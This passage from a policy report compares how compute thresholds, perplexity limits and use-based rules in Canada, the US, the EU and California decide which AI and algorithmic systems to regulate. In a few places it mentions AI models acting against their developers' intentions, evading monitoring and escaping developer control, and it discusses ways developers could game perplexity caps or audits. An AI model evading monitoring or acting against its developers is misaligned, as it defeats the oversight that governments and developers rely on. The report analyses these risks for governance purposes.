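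No spreadsheet formula could have done either of these things, however badly its designer chose the weights. The incidents also show a weakness in relying on use triggers alone. Both happened during training or testing, before a hospital, bank or benefits agency had used the models, so a rule based on the customer's purpose would not yet have applied. A compute threshold can apply while the developer is still planning the training run.

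The thresholds did not prevent the incidents, although the EU's duties and California's law were already in effect. This is weak evidence against using compute as the trigger, because the EU could not yet enforce its rules in July. The incidents show that selecting the right models achieves little if the resulting duties are weak or unenforced.

### Hooker's critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

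Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, half the EU threshold, and would be just as dangerous. Supporters of compute governance expected this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warned that better hardware and software would gradually make many compute-based measures less effective.

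A developer can also build on an existing model. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can become similarly capable with much less compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then fine-tuned it to write malicious software, the total would rise only to about 9.1 × 10²⁴. The model would still be below the threshold but could be much more dangerous.

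Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses when it runs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular computer on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Repeated attempts make the model far more effective without any extra training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it. Counting run-time computation would be difficult, since the total depends on how each customer uses the model. However, the same paper notes that a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

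Hooker's broadest objection is that harm depends on context. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about discrimination in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to transcribe court hearings or to sort job applications, and a fair result means something different in each case. The researchers find that rules for such models address acute risks much more than discrimination that builds up over many decisions.

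### How well the replies hold up

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the gaps exist and recommend ways to close them. They think legislators rely on compute because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models. Both sides therefore agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but disagree about whether a filter that misses some dangerous models is still worth having and whether governments will update it in time.

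A compute threshold is worth having if it catches a large share of the dangerous models and regulators have another way to catch the rest. In the EU, the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. Distillation is a less serious gap because the smaller model has to be trained from a powerful one. If regulators have examined the powerful model, they have some warning of what the smaller one might do.

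Updating the threshold may be the harder problem, because it can come to cover too many models as well as too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. An evaluation unit of 36 people would then have more than four models per person, many of them well behind the best available. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would keep the number manageable, but it would also exempt older models from scrutiny even though they were no less dangerous than before.

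The EU threshold also reflects how companies trained models when legislators drafted it. At that time, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that progress through larger pretraining runs might be coming to an end, which would invalidate the main assumption behind these laws.

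OpenAI's figures suggest this was only partly right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Pretraining then started improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. California's law handles either pattern fairly well because the operations it counts include those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

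### Perplexity as a substitute for compute

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on what pretraining achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, called for developers to share a measure named perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the average of −ln p is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the average of −ln p, which they call the loss.

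Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be losses, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure in a wider proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

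Perplexity solves one of the problems Hooker raised. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the drawbacks.

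Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

He also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could stay within the limit by changing its training method so that the loss looks worse, without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never produces it. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick immediately,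 but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from an honest change of method.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track other measures alongside loss, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

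Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to those models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

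Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems. They think auditors would probably catch blatant cheating and that developers could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in place, without using them. Capability could then jump if the cap ended or a company broke it.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the strongest objection to using perplexity as a measure, but it applies less to compute, because a legal threshold can include the operations spent on reinforcement learning, as California's does. Perplexity does reflect improvements in training methods that a count of operations misses, so using both measures would leave fewer gaps than using either alone. Neither reflects what customers do with a model at run time, so regulators would still have to test finished models.

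### Which harms a compute trigger can address

A training-compute threshold is defensible for harms that require broad capability and could happen before any customer uses the model, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, expert-level help with biological weapons and escape from a developer's control. Few developers can train such models, they can afford the tests, and a mistake could hurt a very large number of people. Crossing the threshold should only trigger an examination, and a regulator should be able to change the threshold and to examine a dangerous model below it.

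A compute threshold provides no information about the harms of the six systems. A model's training compute does not show whether it predicts cost instead of illness, whether a race factor delays a transplant, or whether a computer charges people for debts they do not owe. An agency does not show that its model is safe by keeping training below 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose DUO replaced its lookup table with a very large language model that read students' files and recommended whom to visit. The developer would have to test the model for systemic risks, but those tests would not show whether inspectors were visiting students from migrant families more often. Only DUO could check that, because it would have the list of visits. Raman and colleagues therefore want organisations that use general-purpose models to run their own evaluations, in addition to any by the developer.

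## Rules triggered by how a system is used

The organisation that uses a model is usually the only one that can see everyone the model affects, so Canada's federal government, American bank regulators, the European Union and California have all written rules that put the main duties on that organisation. These rules differ in which uses they cover, how much human involvement exempts a system, and when someone has to check the system.

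### Canada's directive and its four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to most federal departments. It covers technology that makes, or helps an official make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists fixed rules and regression alongside neural networks. The directive covers systems that only give an officer a score, as well as those that help decide whom to investigate.

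A department does not have to assess software that automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, is outside the directive because of the law that created the agency.

The department fills in a questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. The algorithm accounts for only 15 of those points, compared with 52 for the impact on people and 55 for the data. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The result determines the system's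 level. The duties below come from a 2024 copy of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Share of risk points | Expected impact | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief | None | The system alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
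| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards and tell people how to challenge a decision. The outside review requirement has a large loophole. A department can meet it by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, so the 2009 kidney equation would have passed.

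### Scoring the DUO profile and income averaging

If the directive had applied in the Netherlands, it would have covered DUO's profile from the start, because the profile scored students to help decide whom to investigate. This would have been true whether a committee or a regression produced the points. Under the AI Act, whether the profile is covered might depend on which of them did.

Income averaging is a harder case because it was a calculation. The better reading is that the directive would have covered the 2016 system, because that system replaced the judgement of compliance officers, and no law required them to average income. But the 2015 proposal to the Australian Cabinet stated that how income was assessed would not change. Officials who believed that could have classed the system as an exempt calculation and skipped the questionnaire.

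The points in this table are rough estimates, made only to show how the scoring works.

| Area | Maximum | DUO, with what it knew in 2012 | DUO, with the evidence from 2024 | Income averaging, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 16 | 34 | 40 |
| Data | 55 | 20 | 31 | 27 |
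| Total | 169 | 54 (32%) | 90 (53%) | 95 (56%) |
| Level | | II | III | III |

DUO's profile moves up a level only because the evidence improves. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer, so an agency that has never looked for bias gets a lower score than one that has found some. Good safeguards could also bring the 2024 score back down to 76.5 points (90 × 0.85), or 45%, which is Level II.

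In DUO's case, the level would have mattered less than the bias test, since people already chose whom to visit. DUO had no data on students' backgrounds, but it could have asked Statistics Netherlands for totals, as investigators did in 2024. The level would have mattered a great deal for income averaging, because Level III would have required a human to make the final decision on each debt. That would have ruled out the automated debts of 2016, but not the false debts that staff calculated by the same method a year earlier.

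The directive also requires departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage. Australian officials got legal warnings in 2014 and went ahead anyway. A plain explanation to each recipient would probably have helped more, because someone who reads that the department divided her annual pay by 26 can see what is wrong.

### Reviews and compliance in Canada

The government has revised the directive several times, including in 2023, when it gave departments a year to make existing systems meet new requirements for bias testing, explanations and outside review. For the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time an official overrides the system. Before launching a system, departments would also send the Secretariat a summary of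 how it is fair and effective. The proposed text leaves out the section on consequences for non-compliance, which had referred to government-wide rules.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish the results in late spring 2025, according to the timetable in its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The questionnaire in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has also grown. An earlier edition had 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards.

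Compliance is difficult to measure because departments decide for themselves whether a system needs an assessment. They have to publish the assessments they complete, but a system they wrongly treat as exempt will not have one, so counting published assessments cannot give a compliance rate. For the same reason, the directive's record so far doesn't show whether it would have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, whose managers were determined to proceed.

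### American guidance on bank models

American bank regulators have the longest experience of overseeing ordinary statistical models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known as SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The definition includes methods based on expert judgement if their output is a number. A points table like DUO's would qualify, as would income averaging, which estimates fortnightly pay by assuming it is steady.

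Under this guidance, risk increases with complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, broader use, and larger potential impact. A simple formula that a bank uses on every customer could therefore need more scrutiny than an elaborate one it uses on a small portfolio.

The central principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed, objective people with enough influence to get a model changed. The 2011 guidance called for the people who validate a model to have some independence from those who build and use it. It also told banks to identify and justify any proxies in their data, the check that the cost score needed. It warned that users may think a model is low-risk because its results favour their institution. DUO made much the same mistake when it took a high rate of detected misuse as proof that its profile worked.

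On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which defines a model as a "complex quantitative method". The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It thus excludes both the simplest tools and the most complex ones. It doesn't define "complex", but it still covers traditional statistical models, so a bank would be unwise to assume that every regression is exempt.

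The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is much less demanding than the old guidance, which required a lot of work from banks. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Excluding arithmetic from the definition of a model was a poor way to reduce the burden. The new guidance already lets a bank do little more than list and monitor a model that is immaterial, judged by its purpose and how much business depends on it. That provision would have reduced the work for harmless spreadsheets while still covering harmful ones. Instead, a calculation like Robodebt's division falls outside the definition however many people it affects, although the regulators still expect banks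 to choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover.

Both versions are also concerned mainly with losses to the bank. A score that wrongly refuses good borrowers may cost the bank very little.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law focuses on the person instead of the institution. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains that an earlier EU directive regulated automated decisions and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expanded the protection. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

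On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the word "solely" does not exclude credit agencies just because they calculate scores but do not lend money. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that a score that was too low almost always led to a refusal. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank that refused the loan did not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency had not made the decision to refuse.

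The test depends on what the user does with the score, so the same formula can count as the decision at one bank and only as advice at another. The court did not set a percentage, but suppose 100 applicants score below a lender's cut-off. If the lender refuses 97 of them, the score is very likely the decision, but if it reads their files and refuses 55, the score is probably only advice.

If this test had applied to the transplant list, it would probably have covered the kidney equation, because waiting time depended on whether the estimate was above 20. The automated debts of 2016 would have been covered even without the ruling, but Australia had a law authorising automation, which might have exempted them if it contained proper safeguards. It is doubtful whether DUO's profile would be covered, because caseworkers relied on the scores but added their own criteria, and someone would also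 have to show that selection for a home visit has a significant effect.

Regulators have tried to define what a human must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the authority's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out. Review by a clerk who sees only the score would therefore not be enough.

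### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, meaning those about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, must comply by January 1, 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its output and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. They must also assess the risks to privacy, by the end of 2027 for uses that began before 2026.

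The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so merely signing off on the output is not enough. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped this in 2025 after businesses objected to the cost. The final version is narrower than the SCHUFA test in one important respect, because a lender can rely heavily on a score and remain exempt if its staff do a real review.

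California's civil rights regulator has employment rules, in effect since October 2025, that are broader than the privacy rules. They cover even systems that only help a human make a decision about a job. An employer that uses a score to shortlist applicants may therefore be subject to the employment rules but not the privacy rules.

### Which of the six systems each rule would have caught

For the next table, we assume each rule was in force at the time and applied to the organisations involved, whatever their country or sector.

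| Rule | Property it acts on | Systems it would have caught | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Mainly severity; autonomy affects the duties | DUO's profile; income averaging, if officials did not class it as a calculation; arguably the kidney equation at the transplant cut-off | Before launch |
| Bank guidance, 2011 | Scale and severity, along with complexity and uncertainty | All six | Before first use, then through monitoring |
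| Bank guidance, 2026 | Complexity first, then scale and severity | Sepsis alert and cost score; probably PredPol and the kidney equation; not income averaging | Usually before first use |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Autonomy and severity | Income averaging from September 2016; probably the kidney equation; possibly the cost score | In practice, often after someone complains |
| California's privacy rules | Autonomy and severity | Possibly the kidney equation; not welfare debts, which are not among the listed decisions | Notice before use |

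This assumption overstates the reach of California's rules the most. They apply to businesses, not government agencies, and exempt most medical records, so they would have covered none of the six.

None of the rules is triggered by feedback, which can leave a gap for systems like PredPol. PredPol's forecasts were about places, so a rule about decisions on individuals does not obviously apply, even though officers then stopped and arrested individuals in those places. Canadian departments must state whether an algorithm will learn as they use it, but the answer would not reveal a feedback loop like PredPol's, which would change the crime records but not the formula.

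### When a human signature takes a system outside the rule

A rule that depends on a system's autonomy gives organisations a reason to describe their systems as advisory. According to *When is a decision automated*, the British Home Office defended its tool for sorting visa applications against a legal challenge by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case. Sorting can matter a great deal if officials then treat one pile of applications with more suspicion, as DUO's caseworkers did with students who had high scores.

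New York City's law on hiring tools has a similar weakness. Raman and colleagues point out that it exempted tools with human oversight, even though studies have found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

Canada avoids this problem by covering systems that assist a decision, and its proposed log of overrides would help show whether a system described as assisting is in practice making the decision. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and an audit finds that 100 of the flags are wrong. If caseworkers reversed only five flags, they caught at most 5% of the errors. The agency needs the audit as well as the log, because a low override rate could also mean that the system is accurate.

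### Self-assessment, unknown scale and hidden feedback

Self-assessment takes few resources, and the department usually knows most about its own system. But the people filling in the form often want the project to go ahead, and Canada's treatment of unknown answers gives them a reason not to investigate. Giving unknown answers the highest score would reverse that incentive. It would also put some harmless systems at too high a level until someone gathered the facts, which seems acceptable for questions about harm to people but excessive for minor technical details.

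The scale of a system's use is hard to know at launch. The first hospital to install Epic's sepsis model could not have known that hundreds would follow, and the kidney equation's developers did not control which laboratories adopted it. A regulator could require a new review whenever use passes a set threshold, such as 10,000 people and then 100,000. Canada already treats a change in the population affected as a significant modification. The seller of a commercial product is best placed to report total use, because each customer sees only its own.

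Feedback is even harder to identify in advance, because it may not exist until people start acting on the system's output. Canada could at least add a question to its questionnaire about whether a different score would change the data that the department collects next. A department that answered yes would have to log its actions and make some random checks from launch.

### The burden on harmless spreadsheets

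A definition as broad as the one in the 2011 bank guidance could cover almost every spreadsheet in an organisation. If an agency has 1,000 spreadsheets and one person needs a week to answer Canada's 106 questions for each, the work will take that person about 20 years. Most of the spreadsheets will be used for routine tasks such as ordering stationery or adding up travel expenses.

Staff could solve most of this problem by first checking whether a spreadsheet's result affects what any person receives, owes or has to undergo. Screening 1,000 spreadsheets at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. Only those that affect people in these ways would need the longer questionnaire, and income averaging would be among them.

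California's privacy rules take a similar approach. They exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets, as long as these do not replace human decision-making. The exemption therefore depends on how the tool is used, whereas the 2026 bank guidance exempts simple arithmetic regardless of its use.

### Setting the scope by several dimensions

Raman and colleagues propose setting the scope of fairness rules by how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid or contest the system, how widely it operates, and which groups bear the harm. They reject a single threshold because even a logistic regression can discriminate severely when it is used to decide who gets credit or a job. They also cite organ allocation, which needs very little computation, but people on a waiting list cannot go elsewhere.

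They also want rules to apply to the whole system, including its data, staff and procedures, with lighter duties for smaller organisations. Covering the whole system would suit the cases well, because an auditor who examined only DUO's points table would have missed how the caseworkers used it, and one who examined only the kidney equation would have missed the transplant cut-off.

The dimensions are difficult to combine. Canada adds up points, which can hide an extreme score in one area. A system with all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the type of decision, but none for anything else, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That is Level II, so it could make decisions without a human. A very harmful calculation that uses little data could get such a result.

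A regulator could instead base the level on the highest-scoring dimension. A system with the maximum impact score would then be at Level IV, however simple its algorithm and however little data it used. More systems would need a thorough review, so the regulator would have to set a fairly high threshold for each dimension. Adding points within each dimension would still be better than adding them across all dimensions, because using a well-understood algorithm does not reduce the size of a wrongful debt.

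### Choosing among equally accurate models

Even a rule that covers the right systems can fail if a developer can choose its model to suit the audit. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about the same person. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied how a company could exploit this. Suppose a rejected applicant sues a lender that no longer has the model it used. The lender could train hundreds of new models and present one that looks reasonable and also rejects her.

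The researchers tried this on four public datasets. They trained more than 2,000 models on each and kept those whose error was at most 1% worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. For 38% of defendants in the COMPAS data, at least one of these models reversed the decision. The figure was 49% for German loan applicants, in a test group of only 200, and 5% in a census dataset about income. Adding checks on calibration, ranking and differences between groups reduced these figures to 23%, 35% and 3%.

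They also edited trained models directly to change one person's prediction while leaving nearly everyone else's the same. This reversed the decision for every person they tested except one, with almost no loss of measured accuracy. Whether an auditor can detect either method depends on what the developer must hand over.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
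| Documents and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the ability to test the model with new cases | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| Also a plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

Chou and colleagues then reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings. Nearly all the rules rely on documentation, and some allow regulators to test the model or demand its code and data in certain cases. None requires developers to register in advance how they will choose a model. Canada's directive guarantees documentation and sometimes allows testing, so both methods could pass. The 2026 bank guidance relies on the bank's own review.

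Complexity matters here because the editing method works on any individual only if the model is flexible enough, which roughly means having at least as many adjustable numbers as there are people in the data. The model that the researchers edited for COMPAS had 24,000 trees. Nobody could do the same to a regression with three weights, because changing a weight to alter one person's score would also alter many other people's scores. The experiments did not test whether a developer could pick a convenient regression or points table from many candidates. The developer probably could, but would have fewer candidates to choose from.

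A regulator could therefore decide whether to examine a system based on its effect on people, and demand more evidence if the system is more complex. For DUO's profile, the scoring rules and a list of visits would be enough to start an audit. For Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees, the auditor would also need the code and training data.

Chou and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. This is less practical for a model that a company keeps updating, so they suggest that companies save a dated copy of every version. A court or regulator could then judge each disputed decision by the version used to make it.
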